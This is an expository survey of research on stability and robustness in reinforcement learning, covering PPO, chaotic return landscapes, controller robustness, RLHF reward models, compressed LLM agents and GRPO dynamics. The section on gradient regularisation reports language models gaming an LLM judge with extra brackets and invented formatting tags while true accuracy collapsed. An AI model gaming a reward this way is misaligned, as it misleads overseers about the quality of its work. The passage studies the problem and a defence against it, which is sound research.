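Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, looked for a cheaper way to stabilise PPO. The usual PPO critic estimates only the average return from each state. They replaced it with a critic that estimates the whole distribution of returns, and then used two of its moments:

- Skewness is the average of ((return − mean)/standard deviation)³. It is zero for a symmetric distribution and negative for one with a long lower tail.
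- Kurtosis is the same average with a fourth power. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme returns are more common.

If the return is 3,300 in 90% of cases and 300 in the rest, its distribution has a skewness of about −2.7 and a kurtosis of about 8.1. One version of the method subtracts a multiple of the skewness from the advantage estimates that PPO uses to update the policy, and the other subtracts a multiple of the kurtosis.

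Jabs and colleagues trained each method for 60 million steps with ten seeds per task. The table gives the standard deviation of the return after one update, so lower numbers mean a more stable policy.

| Task | PPO | Rejecting updates | New critic only | Kurtosis penalty | Skewness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 94 | 77 | 98 |
| Half-cheetah | 265 | 370 | 313 | 413 | 288 |
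| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 234 | 58 | 142 |
| Walker | 799 | 643 | 1,246 | 196 | 227 |

The kurtosis penalty reduced the spread by about 75% for the hopper and the walker and by 27% for the ant, but increased it by 56% for the half-cheetah. Jabs and colleagues describe the final returns as comparable across methods but show them only in a chart, so any loss in return is harder to judge than the gain in stability. The standard deviation reflects unusually good returns as well as bad ones, so it doesn't directly measure how often an update makes the robot fall.

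They attribute PPO's instability to a critic that doesn't track the changes in return that updates cause. The correlation between the critic's values and the returns after an update was 0.74 for the half-cheetah, about 0.5 for the ant and the hopper, and 0.20 for the walker. The explanation fits the half-cheetah and the walker, but the ant and the hopper had almost the same correlation and very different gains, and four tasks are too few to settle the question.

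It is also unclear why the penalties work. In the published formula, they depend only on the state, so they change the advantage of every action in that state by the same amount. Subtracting the same number from every arm's reward in a bandit leaves the exact policy gradient unchanged. The benefit may therefore come from less noise in the gradient or from an interaction with PPO's limit on policy changes. The skewness penalty also has the wrong sign for a long lower tail, because the skewness is then negative and subtracting it raises the advantage.

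### When the return has no gradient

Why should such small updates matter so much? Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, propose chaos as a cause. Suppose two copies of a robot follow the same policy from starting states a tiny distance δ apart. After t moves, the distance between them is roughly

$$\delta\, e^{\lambda t}.$$

The rate λ is the Lyapunov exponent, which shares only a name with the Lyapunov function. The maximal exponent is the long-run growth rate of the starting displacement that grows fastest. If it is positive, tiny differences grow exponentially until the range of possible states limits them.

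Discounting works against this growth, because a difference at move t affects the return only in proportion to γᵗ. The discounted difference is δ times e^((λ + log γ)t), which shrinks over time if

$$\lambda < -\log\gamma$$

and grows if λ is larger. For γ = 0.99, the threshold is −log 0.99 ≈ 0.01005, so it is enough for the distance to grow by slightly more than 1% per move. For γ = 0.9, the threshold is about 0.105, or 11% per move.

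Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a system whose state is a single number between −1 and 1. Each move multiplies the state by a constant until it reaches a limit, and the penalty for each move is the state's distance from zero. The state is like the tilt of a robot that can't correct its balance. If the state starts at exactly zero, the robot never tilts and the total penalty is 0.

If the tilt grows by 5% per move and γ is 0.99, λ is about 0.049, which is above the threshold. The total discounted cost is then about 7.3 for a starting tilt of 10⁻⁶, 1.75 for 10⁻⁹ and 0.42 for 10⁻¹². Making the tilt a thousand times smaller divides the cost by only about four. The cost per unit of tilt therefore grows without limit as the tilt shrinks, so the cost has no finite slope at zero. If the tilt grew by only 0.5% per move, the cost of a very small tilt would be about 198 times the tilt, which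 is a finite slope.

The general theorem covers changes in the policy's parameters too. When λ exceeds the threshold, a parameter change of size δ changes the return by at most a constant times

$$\delta^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{-\log\gamma}{\lambda}.$$

For the tilting robot, the exponent α is about 0.21. When α is below 1, the bound allows the return to have no gradient but doesn't prove that it has none. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that if every state has the same cost, the landscape is flat whatever α is. The tilting robot shows that the bound can't be improved in general, but the slope of its landscape is infinite at only one starting state, so the landscape isn't a fractal, which would be rough almost everywhere.

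Experiments provide the evidence for rough landscapes over a wider range. Wang and colleagues gave networks random weights and measured the return at closely spaced points along a line in weight space. For a simple pendulum, the curve was nearly straight. For the acrobot, a chaotic double pendulum, it was very jagged at γ = 0.99, and the estimated α was 0.43 at γ = 0.9. The hopper's curve was nearly straight at γ = 0.8, began to roughen at 0.9 and was jagged at 0.99, which is consistent with the threshold.

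But these policies were untrained, and a trained gait may behave differently. If a robot recovers from small pushes, nearby trajectories come back together except for a shift in timing, so the exponent isn't positive. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Rahn and colleagues measured the exponent of a trained walking policy.

The theorem also assumes episodes of infinite length. Wang and colleagues note that the return has a gradient if episodes are finite and the physics is smooth. But with λ = 0.05, a difference could in principle grow by a factor of e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, over 1,000 moves. The gradient could then be accurate only over a distance far shorter than the algorithm's steps, which would make it no help. Rahn and colleagues also didn't discount returns, so late differences counted in full. Chaos is therefore a plausible but unproven cause of the noisy neighbourhoods.

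A discontinuity in the reward can cause similar drops without chaos. *Zero Collapse* (2026) studies policies close to an edge beyond which the reward is flat. Once an update crosses the edge, the algorithm gets few informative samples and struggles to recover. Limiting how far each update can move the parameters kept the reward high in all three runs at every setting tested. Smaller steps would help much less on a fractal landscape. With α = 0.21, making a step a thousand times smaller reduces the largest possible change in return only about fourfold.

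### Why policy gradient can still work

In *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods*, Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024) explain why policy gradient can train walking robots even though the landscape is so rough. These methods add random noise to actions during training, so the algorithm follows the slope of an average over nearby actions. This average is smooth even if the values of the individual actions are not.

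Suppose the value of an action has ripples 0.1 apart. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 reduces them to 0.7% of their height, while ripples 1 apart keep 95% of theirs. Noise therefore smooths out small-scale roughness while preserving the broad shape, but more noise also flattens narrow peaks, and the best policy may be on one of them. In a task where the hopper had to stand, training failed with too little noise and with too much. The noise usually shrinks during training, so the small-scale roughness affects the policy more as training progresses.

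Rough landscapes may also make it harder for the critic to estimate returns. In *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (Wang, Zhang and Gao, 2025), a basic policy gradient method matched or beat PPO on standard robot tasks once its critic received more updates per round. On the hopper, ordinary PPO regularly exceeded its limit on policy changes, yet did better than a version that made fewer passes over the data and stayed within the limit. The paper's explanation is that a small policy change can alter the true returns faster than the critic learns them. The experiments show that a more accurate critic helps, but not that a fractal landscape is the reason.

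### Ending the episode at a fall

The landscape's shape also depends on when an episode ends. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues, 2019) studied a pendulum whose motor force is one parameter times its angle from upright. A value of about −0.1 holds the pendulum upright. A value near 0 lets it hang down, which saves effort and creates a second, worse optimum.

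Ending the episode once the pendulum tips more than 2 radians removes this second optimum, because the pendulum can no longer collect reward while hanging. However, if every move is penalized, ending the episode early avoids further penalties. This creates a new false optimum at a parameter of 0.5, where the motor throws the pendulum past the limit as quickly as possible. A bonus for every move before the episode ends, or a reward that is never negative, prevents this.

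Hämäläinen and colleagues found a similar benefit for a simulated humanoid whose policy had more than two million parameters. Plots of the landscape showed fewer local optima when episodes ended as soon as anything but the feet touched the ground.

These smoother plots are consistent with the sudden failures after one update. Ending an episode when the robot falls removes poor optima where it lies on the ground, but it also means that the robot loses all the remaining reward after one fall. The landscape can therefore have fewer false optima overall but steeper drops close to a good gait. Early endings can't be the only cause of the drops, because the half-cheetah also has noisy neighbourhoods and its episodes never end early. Neither study tested the effect of early endings directly by comparing the distribution of returns after an update in the same task with and without them.

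### What two-dimensional pictures can show

The policy networks in Rahn and colleagues' study have over 65,000 parameters, but a landscape plot can show only two directions in parameter space at a time. Hämäläinen and colleagues chose two random directions through a good policy and plotted the return on the plane they span.

If a two-dimensional slice of the cost landscape isn't convex, the full landscape isn't either, because every slice through a convex landscape is convex. Similarly, if the valley around an optimum looks narrow and elongated in the slice, the full valley is at least as elongated. But two peaks that look separate in the slice may be joined outside it.

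A smooth picture proves much less, because a random slice can miss peaks and hide flat directions. Hämäläinen and colleagues give an example with two bell-shaped peaks, one at (1, 1, …, 1) and the other, 80% as high, at (−1, −1, …, −1). In ten dimensions, a random plane through the first peak typically passes so far from the second that the second peak's height on the plane is less than a ten-millionth of the first's. Similarly, if the cost rises in half of 10,000 directions and stays constant in the rest, almost every random slice looks like a round bowl, because each random direction mixes both kinds.

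Rahn and colleagues instead drew planes through two actual updates, which show where the algorithm might go next. But if 1% of updates make a robot fall, two randomly chosen updates will both be harmless 98% of the time. Only about one in 23,000 samples of 1,000 updates would contain no failures.

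## Trained controllers under disturbance: when a settled policy is robust

Once training ends, updates can no longer worsen a controller's performance, but other disturbances can. Its sensors are noisy, its motors differ from the simulated ones, and engineers may compress its network before installing it. Training maximises the return under training conditions, which may be a poor guide to the return under other conditions.

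### The best average return can include unstable control

In *Example When Local Optimal Policies Contain Unstable Control*, Song, Slotine and Pham (2022) argue that a policy at a maximum of return can still be unstable on some of the machines it controls, and they use a small example to show why.

Suppose a policy repeatedly commands a joint to correct K times its remaining angle error. An ordinary motor moves exactly as far as commanded, so each move multiplies the error by 1 − K. A strong motor moves 2.1 times as far as commanded, so each move multiplies the error by 1 − 2.1K. Control is stable if the error shrinks, which for the strong motor requires K to be below about 0.952.

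At K = 1, an ordinary motor reaches the target in one move. A strong motor overshoots further with each move, and its errors over ten moves add up to 17.5 times the initial error. But if only one motor in 500 is strong, the average total is 0.035. Lowering K to 0.9 would stabilise every motor but raise the average to 0.122. K = 1 gives the lowest average, so a perfect optimiser would choose it even though it makes control of the strong motors unstable.

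If one motor in 50 were strong, the best K would be about 0.9, but the edge of stability would still be at 0.952. That edge depends only on the physics of each motor, while the average return at each K also depends on how common each motor is and how long an episode lasts. Over 50 moves, K = 1 would give an average total of about 2.6, and K = 0.9 would be much better.

Song and colleagues tested the idea with PPO on a simulated peg that had to touch a surface at a given position with a given force. The surface's stiffness varied between 1 and 31. The reward penalised both errors and abrupt changes in control, and training episodes lasted 8 seconds, about four times as long as the peg needed to reach its target. Every thousand episodes, they tested the policy in 8,000 runs of 16 seconds each.

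In some test runs the peg oscillated or drifted away, even though the learning curve looked stable. The share of runs with a final error above 0.2 rose from 0.06% after 5,000 training episodes to 0.14% after 6,000 and 0.85% after 9,000. The peg can drift because a policy can hold it near the target for the 8 seconds that count in training and lose it later.

In a second version, Song and colleagues limited how steeply the control could change with the network's inputs. None of this version's test runs had large oscillations or drift. Its return was about −70, compared with −100 for ordinary PPO, so ordinary PPO had found at best a local maximum.

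Song and colleagues then shifted the response times of the peg and the shape of the surface by up to 50%, and the stiffness by up to 100%. Most runs with ordinary PPO missed the required accuracy, with force errors of up to about 2.5, while the largest force errors with the constraint were around 0.14. They attribute the poor generalisation to the rare unstable behaviour. However, a limit on steepness could also help in other ways, and the constraint used a model of the dynamics that ordinary PPO lacked. They acknowledge that how often this problem occurs in practice is an open question.

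### From flat reward to robust actions

Lee and Yoon proposed a condition for robustness in their 2025 paper *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*. A maximum is flat if the return hardly changes when the parameters move a little in any direction. Lee and Yoon assumed that the return is constant within a ball around the maximum. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, relax this assumption and allow the return J to fall by up to L within a distance E of the maximum φ\*:

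$$J(\phi^*) - J(\phi^*+\epsilon) \le L \quad\text{whenever}\quad \|\epsilon\| \le E.$$

The local learning coefficient also describes flatness, but through the volume of nearby parameters that are almost as good.

The next step is to turn changes in parameters into changes in actions. Suppose the action in some state is 3w, where w is a parameter. Changing w by up to 0.1 changes the action by up to 0.3. If no such change in w lowers the return by more than 0.01, then neither does any change of up to 0.3 in that action. With many parameters, the factor 3 becomes the Jacobian, which is the matrix of slopes of the actions with respect to the parameters. For small changes in the parameters, the action changes by at most about the size of the Jacobian times E.

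Ackermann and colleagues then bound the slope of the reward itself. They consider episodes with a single action, which the policy draws from a normal distribution of fixed width. If moving the average action by D lowers the reward by at most L, and the slope changes by at most β per unit of action, then the slope at the average action is at most L/D + βD/2, plus a term for the policy's randomness.

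Flatness in the parameters is therefore informative about robustness only together with the Jacobian. Suppose an action is w₁w₂ times the input. The settings (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same policy, with the same robustness to wind. But raising w₂ by 0.1 increases the product by 10% from (1, 1) and doubles it from (10, 0.1), so the same policy can be at a flat or a sharp maximum. When a hidden layer is dead, as in the collapsed Atari players, the return is perfectly flat in the weights below that layer, whether or not the policy is robust.

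The disturbance must also be one that a small change in the policy's parameters could reproduce. A motor that delivers 90% of the commanded force may qualify, because smaller commands would have the same effect, but a slippery floor may not if no change in the commands would reproduce its effect. Small errors in the reward have a bounded effect on the return whether the policy is at a flat or a sharp maximum of the return. If every reward changes by at most 0.01 and gamma is 0.9, the return of any policy changes by at most 0.1.

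### Entropy bonuses and noisy observations

In *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025) tested whether an entropy bonus during training makes a controller less sensitive to noise. They used PPO to control two chaotic systems, the Lorenz equations and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. For each system, they trained ten policies at each of five bonus strengths. The bonus shrank to zero over the first quarter of training, so all the policies had the same objective afterwards. The researchers added noise to the observations only in testing.

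A stronger bonus made the policies more robust across the whole range with the Lorenz equations, but with the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation the benefit reversed beyond a certain strength, most clearly at the highest setting. The bonus had been zero for most of training, so it must have changed where training ended up. Ahmed and colleagues' grid experiment also suggested that a temporary bonus can do this.

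The size of the network's weights followed the same pattern. Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues multiplied the norms of the layers together to get an upper limit on how much the average action can change per unit change in input. If this limit is 5, an observation error of 0.1 shifts the average action by at most 0.5. The product tended to fall as the bonus grew, but for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation it rose again at high settings.

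The evidence for flatness is less direct because it comes from the Fisher information rather than from how the return changes around a solution. The Fisher information describes how strongly the action probabilities change with the parameters, and more robust policies tended to have less of it. But for a normally distributed action, it is the squared slope of the average action divided by the variance, so a policy that spreads its actions more widely has a lower value even if its average action is just as sensitive to the parameters. The results connect entropy, smaller weights and robustness to noise, but don't show whether flat reward is the reason.

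### Sharp peaks in a faulty reward

In some tasks, the reward used in training is a substitute for what the developers want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two answers from a language model, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model then learns from the reward model's scores. Reward hacking occurs when a policy finds answers that score well but are bad by the standard the reward was meant to represent. Goal misgeneralisation, by contrast, can occur when the reward is correct throughout training.

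The usual safeguard is a penalty on the KL divergence from the initial policy, since the reward model is most accurate on answers like those it was trained on. The penalty also limits how much the policy can learn. Ackermann and colleagues instead try to steer training towards regions where the reward is accurate.

Ackermann and colleagues reason that two similar answers should have similar true rewards, so if a reward model scores them very differently, at least one score is wrong. Reward models commonly use the difference d between two scores to predict that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)). Suppose the true rewards of two similar answers differ by at most 0.1. People then prefer the better answer at most 52.5% of the time, but a reward model that scores the two answers 2 apart predicts about 88%. Ackermann and colleagues prove that the model's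 prediction error grows at least in proportion to how often the policy produces such pairs. A flat maximum limits how often the policy can produce them.

The algorithm looks for flat maxima by subtracting a multiple of the squared length of the policy gradient from the objective. The gradient is zero at the top of any peak, but training rarely stays exactly there. At a distance of 0.1 from the top of the parabola −kw²/2, the size of the slope is 0.1 if k is 1 and 10 if k is 100, so the penalty is larger near the top of a sharp peak. The algorithm computes the gradient, takes a small trial step along it and computes it again. It uses the difference between the two gradients to determine how to change the parameters to reduce the penalty. In one experiment, this increased the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

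They tested this gradient regularisation on school mathematics problems. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters served as the judge and scored each answer with the correct solution in view. The table gives the true accuracy of the trained models:

| Training | Model with 0.5 billion parameters | Model with 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% |
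| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, the judge's scores rose sharply while accuracy collapsed, because the models learned to add extra brackets and invented formatting tags that confused the judge. The gradient grew sharply as this reward hacking began. When a fixed rule checked the answers instead, the models reached 52.1% and 72.9% accuracy without a penalty, so regularisation made up for much, but not all, of the judge's weakness.

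In a test with general instructions, a 3-billion-parameter model beat reference answers 59.2% of the time with gradient regularisation, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with neither. One language model both supplied the training preferences and judged the final answers, so this comparison would not reveal any bias in that model.

In another experiment, Ackermann and colleagues used summaries of forum posts, with a large reward model as the ground truth. They kept the KL penalty but periodically made the current policy its new reference. After each reset, the gradient rose, then fell once the reward levelled off. The sharpness of the maximum and the error of the training reward model fell with it. For a model with 1 billion parameters, resetting the reference raised the win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%. In theory, repeated resets lead to the same optimum as a single, weaker KL penalty, but no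 fixed penalty they tried did as well. This suggests that the path of training mattered as well as the objective.

The theory needs a meaningful distance between answers, which is hard to define for text. It also assumes that the true reward changes smoothly, but a single wrong digit can make a mathematical answer worthless. The most important problem is that a faulty reward can be flat. If a judge gave full marks to every long answer, small changes to a long answer would not affect the score, so the length of the gradient could not be used to detect the fault. Regularisation could then make this kind of hacking worse. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not observe it.

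### Compressing a language-model agent

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, disturbed the policy itself after training. Their policy is a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that acts by writing commands. In ALFWorld it does simulated household tasks, and in WebShop it has to find and buy a product matching a description.

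Developers often compress such models to reduce the computing power they need. Pruning removes parts of the network, and quantisation rounds each weight to one of a small number of levels. The rounding error is at most about 0.4% of the largest weight in a group with eight bits, 1.6% with six bits and 7% with four bits.

Wang and colleagues compared ordinary training with two methods that disturb the network's internal signals during training. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a standard way to find flat solutions, chooses the disturbance that seems most harmful and then updates the policy under it. Their own method, SPrPO, adds random noise, with less of it where the training objective is most sensitive. The table gives success rates averaged over three runs:

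| Disturbance after training | WebShop: ordinary | WebShop: SAM | WebShop: SPrPO | ALFWorld: ordinary | ALFWorld: SAM | ALFWorld: SPrPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 52% | 60% | 88% | 87% | 92% |
| Strong random noise | 19% | 15% | 30% | 65% | 67% | 76% |
| Pruning 20% of internal channels | 2% | 1% | 12% | 42% | 22% | 47% |
| Six-bit weights | 45% | 35% | 56% | 87% | 86% | 91% |
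| Four-bit weights | 10% | 2% | 8% | 48% | 60% | 48% |

SPrPO helped against most disturbances, although each training step took 67% to 78% longer. With four-bit weights, every method failed on WebShop, including a fourth that added equal noise everywhere. On ALFWorld with four-bit weights, SAM did best, and SPrPO was no better than ordinary training.

These results give only mixed support to the claim that flat reward implies robustness. SAM is meant to find flat solutions, yet on WebShop it did worse than ordinary training in every row. This doesn't clearly refute the claim, because SAM ruined training at its original strength and Wang and colleagues had to make it 20 times weaker. They also didn't measure whether its solutions were flatter. Their plots show a flatter landscape for SPrPO than for ordinary training, but they vary the same kind of internal noise that SPrPO uses in training.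 A policy can be flat in those directions and still be sensitive to the rounding of its weights.

In their theory, the noise needs careful control because an update that helps on average can still hurt under many individual disturbances. To guarantee that an update helps under at least 95% of disturbances, they require the average improvement to be at least 4.4 times its standard deviation across disturbances. In line with this, when they made the noise independent of sensitivity, the success rate on undisturbed WebShop tasks fell from 60% to 49%.

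They also prove that an idealised version of the method produces a robust policy if the initial policy's return varies little under disturbance. They call a policy robust if its return rarely falls far below its own average under disturbance. An agent that failed every time it was disturbed would meet this definition, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a high return.

In one failure with six-bit weights, an agent found the right product and selected the right size. It then kept selecting the same size, 12 times in all, until the episode ended. Clicking the purchase button would have completed the task.

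### Loops in the memory of a trained policy

The agent's parameters were fixed by then, so this failure arose from the dynamics of its behavior. A fixed policy and its environment form a system with its own attractors, and a repeated sequence of actions can be one of them. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for such loops in successful policies.

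A recurrent policy has an internal memory, a list of numbers that it updates after every observation. Li and colleagues trained such policies on small mazes and several video games. In the mazes, the agent sees only the nine cells around it. When it reaches the goal, it returns to the start of the same maze but keeps its memory, so it can use what it has learned without changing its parameters.

After a few attempts, the agents settled on a route. Li and colleagues recorded the agents' memory at each move and projected it onto the few directions in which it varied most. The projected path formed a loop that repeated with each attempt. They found such loops with three types of network and two very different training methods, PPO and an evolutionary algorithm. When they disturbed an agent's position or memory, the path left the loop briefly and then returned, as it would around a limit cycle.

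To measure this return, they ran pairs of simulations that started a tiny distance apart. If δ₀ is the initial distance and δ_K the distance after K moves, the finite-time Lyapunov exponent is essentially

$$\lambda_K = \frac{1}{K}\log\frac{\delta_K}{\delta_0}.$$

This exponent covers only a fixed number of moves, unlike the one used for the walking robots. If the distance falls from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁸ over 100 moves, the exponent is about −0.046. Over 1,000 moves, the exponents of trained policies were concentrated below zero, while those of random networks were positive. The evidence for loops comes from the recorded paths, because paths that converge to a fixed point also have negative exponents.

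The loops may form because the observations repeat. Suppose a network's memory is a single number h, which becomes 0.5h + o after each observation o, and the observations alternate between 1 and 0. Each update halves the difference between any two starting values, so h always approaches an alternation between 4/3 and 2/3. Similarly, restarting the same maze gives the network a nearly periodic sequence of observations, and if the effect of the network's initial state gradually fades, its state will become nearly periodic too.

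The loops might merely reflect the restarts, so Li and colleagues checked whether they could sustain themselves. They replayed recorded observations until the memory settled into a loop, and kept the loop only if the network's own actions would have produced those same observations. Trained networks had loops that passed this test, but random networks had none.

### How the loops relate to behaviour

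Similar routes had similar loops. Li and colleagues represented each route as a map whose values fall with distance from the route, and each loop by its central point in the memory. They then looked for the most strongly correlated pairs of directions, one among the routes and one among the loops. The first ten correlations were all above 0.7. In a control with a randomised network that had to produce the same actions, the correlations dropped quickly after the first three.

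Li and colleagues found stronger evidence that the agents use this structure by intervening on their memory. When they gave an agent only the part of a successful loop's memory that correlated with routes and randomised the rest, it typically settled on the best route after about 50 moves instead of 250. When they randomised only the correlated part, the advantage disappeared.

Li and colleagues suggest that the loops make recurrent policies robust and help them adapt. The recovery from small disturbances supports the claim about robustness, but they compared trained networks with random ones, not with trained policies that lack memory. All their tasks also restart repeatedly, so the loops may not appear in continuous tasks. A stable loop can also produce bad behavior. The shopping agent's repeated click was very persistent, and a mouse that always runs to the wrong corner may also return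 to its route after a push.

### Maps of attraction and repulsion

A single exponent describes one path, but calculating it for many starting states gives a map of where small differences grow and where they shrink. Suppose x is a robot's sideways position as it approaches a pillar at zero, and the robot's trained policy produces the motion dx/dt = x − x³. The equation and its attractors at −1 and 1 are the same as in the earlier steering parameter example, but here the position changes under a fixed policy.

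Over three units of time, the exponents are:

| Starting position | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite-time exponent | 1.00 | 0.19 | −0.63 | −1.31 | −2.00 |

The map has a ridge at zero, where paths separate, which marks the border between the two basins. In two dimensions, such ridges are curves, and they can show where a border is without prior knowledge of the attractors. Attracting regions appear as ridges if the same calculation runs backwards in time, because paths that converge in forward time spread apart in reverse. This requires a model that can run backwards, which many environments don't allow. For example, a robot pressed against a wall could have arrived there in several ways.

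Such a map still doesn't prove that a controller is safe. It covers only the starting states that were simulated. With starting positions at −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75, every exponent for the robot would be negative, and the map would miss the pillar. It also covers a limited time, so a controller that holds a peg steady for 8 seconds can look stable even if the peg drifts away afterwards. Each exponent describes the effect of a tiny initial disturbance, but wind may be strong and continuous. Finally, the paths may converge somewhere dangerous. If every path led into the canal, all the exponents could still be negative.

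A proof has to cover every state in a region, including those between the simulated points. Song and colleagues use a condition from contraction theory, a branch of control theory. The condition requires a measure of distance, which may vary with the state and over time, under which any two nearby paths approach each other at least at some fixed rate. If this holds everywhere, small differences shrink exponentially, and bounded disturbances can push the system only a bounded distance off course. To prove that the system avoids unsafe states, one must also show that its paths stay within a safe region.

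Finding a suitable measure of distance is hard for a neural network controller. Song and colleagues therefore enforce a stricter condition that is easier to check but may exclude some stable controllers. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the dynamics model. In their test with altered pegs and surfaces, the constraint still relied on the original model. The controller performed well, but the proof covers such changes only if the model's error stays within a limit.

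## Language models trained on checkable answers: fixed points of the success rate

In Ackermann and colleagues' experiment, extra brackets and invented tags confused the language model that judged answers. For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace such a judge with a program that compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the trained model's code against tests. The program gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

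If a whole answer counts as one action, each question is a bandit with a vast number of arms, some of which give a reward of 1 and the rest 0. The expected return is the success rate p, the probability that the model answers the question correctly.

### How GRPO updates the model

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is a version of PPO without a critic. The model writes a group of answers, for example 16, to the same question. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The update makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. The objective also includes a KL penalty of strength β for diverging from a reference model, usually the model before this training.

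Normalising the rewards always gives the rarer outcome the stronger effect per answer. If one of five answers is correct, the average reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the correct answer gets a normalised reward of +2 and each wrong one gets −0.5. If four of the five are correct, each correct answer gets +0.5 and the wrong one gets −2.

### A recursion for the success rate

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reduced an idealised version of GRPO to a recursion for p. With a success rate of p, the rewards have an average of p and a variance of p(1 − p). The normalised rewards are therefore

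$$\frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)+\varepsilon}} \ \text{ for a correct answer and } \ \frac{-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)+\varepsilon}} \ \text{ for a wrong one,}$$

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The gap between them is 1/√(p(1 − p) + ε).

In the idealised version, each round finds the policy with the highest possible average of normalised reward minus penalty. This policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(normalised reward/β) and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. The rescaling cancels when the probability of a correct answer is divided by that of a wrong one, which leaves

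$$\frac{p_{\text{next}}}{1-p_{\text{next}}} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)+\varepsilon}}\right).$$

Here p_ref is the reference model's success rate. If E stands for the exponential factor, the next success rate is

$$p_{\text{next}} = \frac{E\,p_{\text{ref}}}{E\,p_{\text{ref}} + 1 - p_{\text{ref}}}.$$

In an example with p_ref = 0.2, β = 1 and ε = 0, training starts from the reference model, so p is initially 0.2 and the gap is 2.5. The first round raises the odds of a correct answer from 0.25 to 0.25 × e^2.5, or about 3.05, which is a success rate of 0.75. The gap is smaller at 0.75, so the success rate falls to 0.72 in the next round, then to 0.70, and settles near 0.68.

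### Two basins

For these settings, the success rate has an attractor near 0.68, an unstable fixed point near 0.935 and another attractor at 1. A rate that starts between about 0.065 and 0.935 converges to the attractor near 0.68, and one that starts outside that range converges to 1. With ε = 0, the formula is undefined at exactly 1, but the rate gets arbitrarily close to it.

Dividing by the standard deviation creates the second attractor. The gap is 2 when p is 0.5, 4.6 when p is 0.95 and 10 when p is 0.99. Wrong answers therefore get a larger penalty as they become rarer, and eventually this outweighs the pull toward the reference model. Without the division, the gap would always be 1, and the success rate would reach 0.40 in one round from any starting point.

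The low starts reach 1 because the formula depends on p only through p(1 − p), so 0.05 and 0.95 give the same next value, 0.96. At 0.05, a correct answer is rare and gets a normalised reward of 4.4. The idealised round keeps this reward fixed until it has found the best policy, although the reward is out of date once correct answers become common. An algorithm that takes small steps and recalculates the rewards after each one would raise p from 0.05 to 0.68 and stop there. With small steps, the basin of 0.68 therefore includes every start below 0.935.

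In this example, a run that starts from the reference model, as Mroueh assumes throughout, never enters the basin of 1. The basin would matter if training began with a model with a success rate of, say, 0.95 but kept the older model as its reference.

The penalty strength β also determines whether there are two attractors at all:

| β | End point from a start of 0.2 | Lower border of the region next to 1 |
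|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | none, as every start leads to 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.935 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.994 |

As β falls to 0.896, the lower attractor and the border approach each other, then meet and disappear. Reducing β from 0.90 to 0.89 therefore moves the end point from 0.81 to 1.

Large idealised rounds can also produce a cycle. Mroueh reports that when p_ref is 0.001 and β is 5, the recursion fails to converge and ends up alternating between success rates of about 0.2% and 6%. Unlike a differential equation with one variable, a recursion can jump back and forth over its fixed point.

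### What the theorems guarantee

If ε is positive, the recursion maps the range from 0 to 1 continuously into itself, so it has at least one fixed point. Mroueh does not guarantee that the fixed point is unique, and the example with β = 1 has three. Convergence is guaranteed only from starts close enough to a fixed point where the slope of the recursion is between −1 and 1. At the fixed point 0.68, the slope is about 0.39, so each round removes about 61% of a small error. At the fixed point 0.935, the slope is about 1.76, so small errors grow.

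Every fixed point is higher than p_ref, provided p_ref is neither 0 nor 1, because the exponential factor in the equation for the odds is always greater than 1. The same argument shows that the success rate exceeds p_ref after every round, even in the run that cycles. But it doesn't rule out a fall from one round to the next, such as the one from 0.75 to 0.68, because it compares each policy only with the reference model.

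GRPO as used in practice differs from the idealised version in several ways. For instance, it normally keeps PPO's limit on changes in probability, often a factor of 1.2, whereas the first idealised round in the example multiplies the probability of each correct answer by about 3.8.

In practice, GRPO also has to estimate the success rate p from a few samples. If p is 0.01, a group of 16 contains no correct answer 85% of the time. All the normalised rewards are then zero, and only the penalty affects the update. The same happens when p is 0.99, because all 16 answers are usually correct. Small groups also limit the gap between the normalised rewards of correct and wrong answers. A single wrong answer among 16 gets −3.87, however rare wrong answers really are. For small steps with β = 1 and groups of 16, the average update loses its attractor at 1 and has only one, near 0.66.

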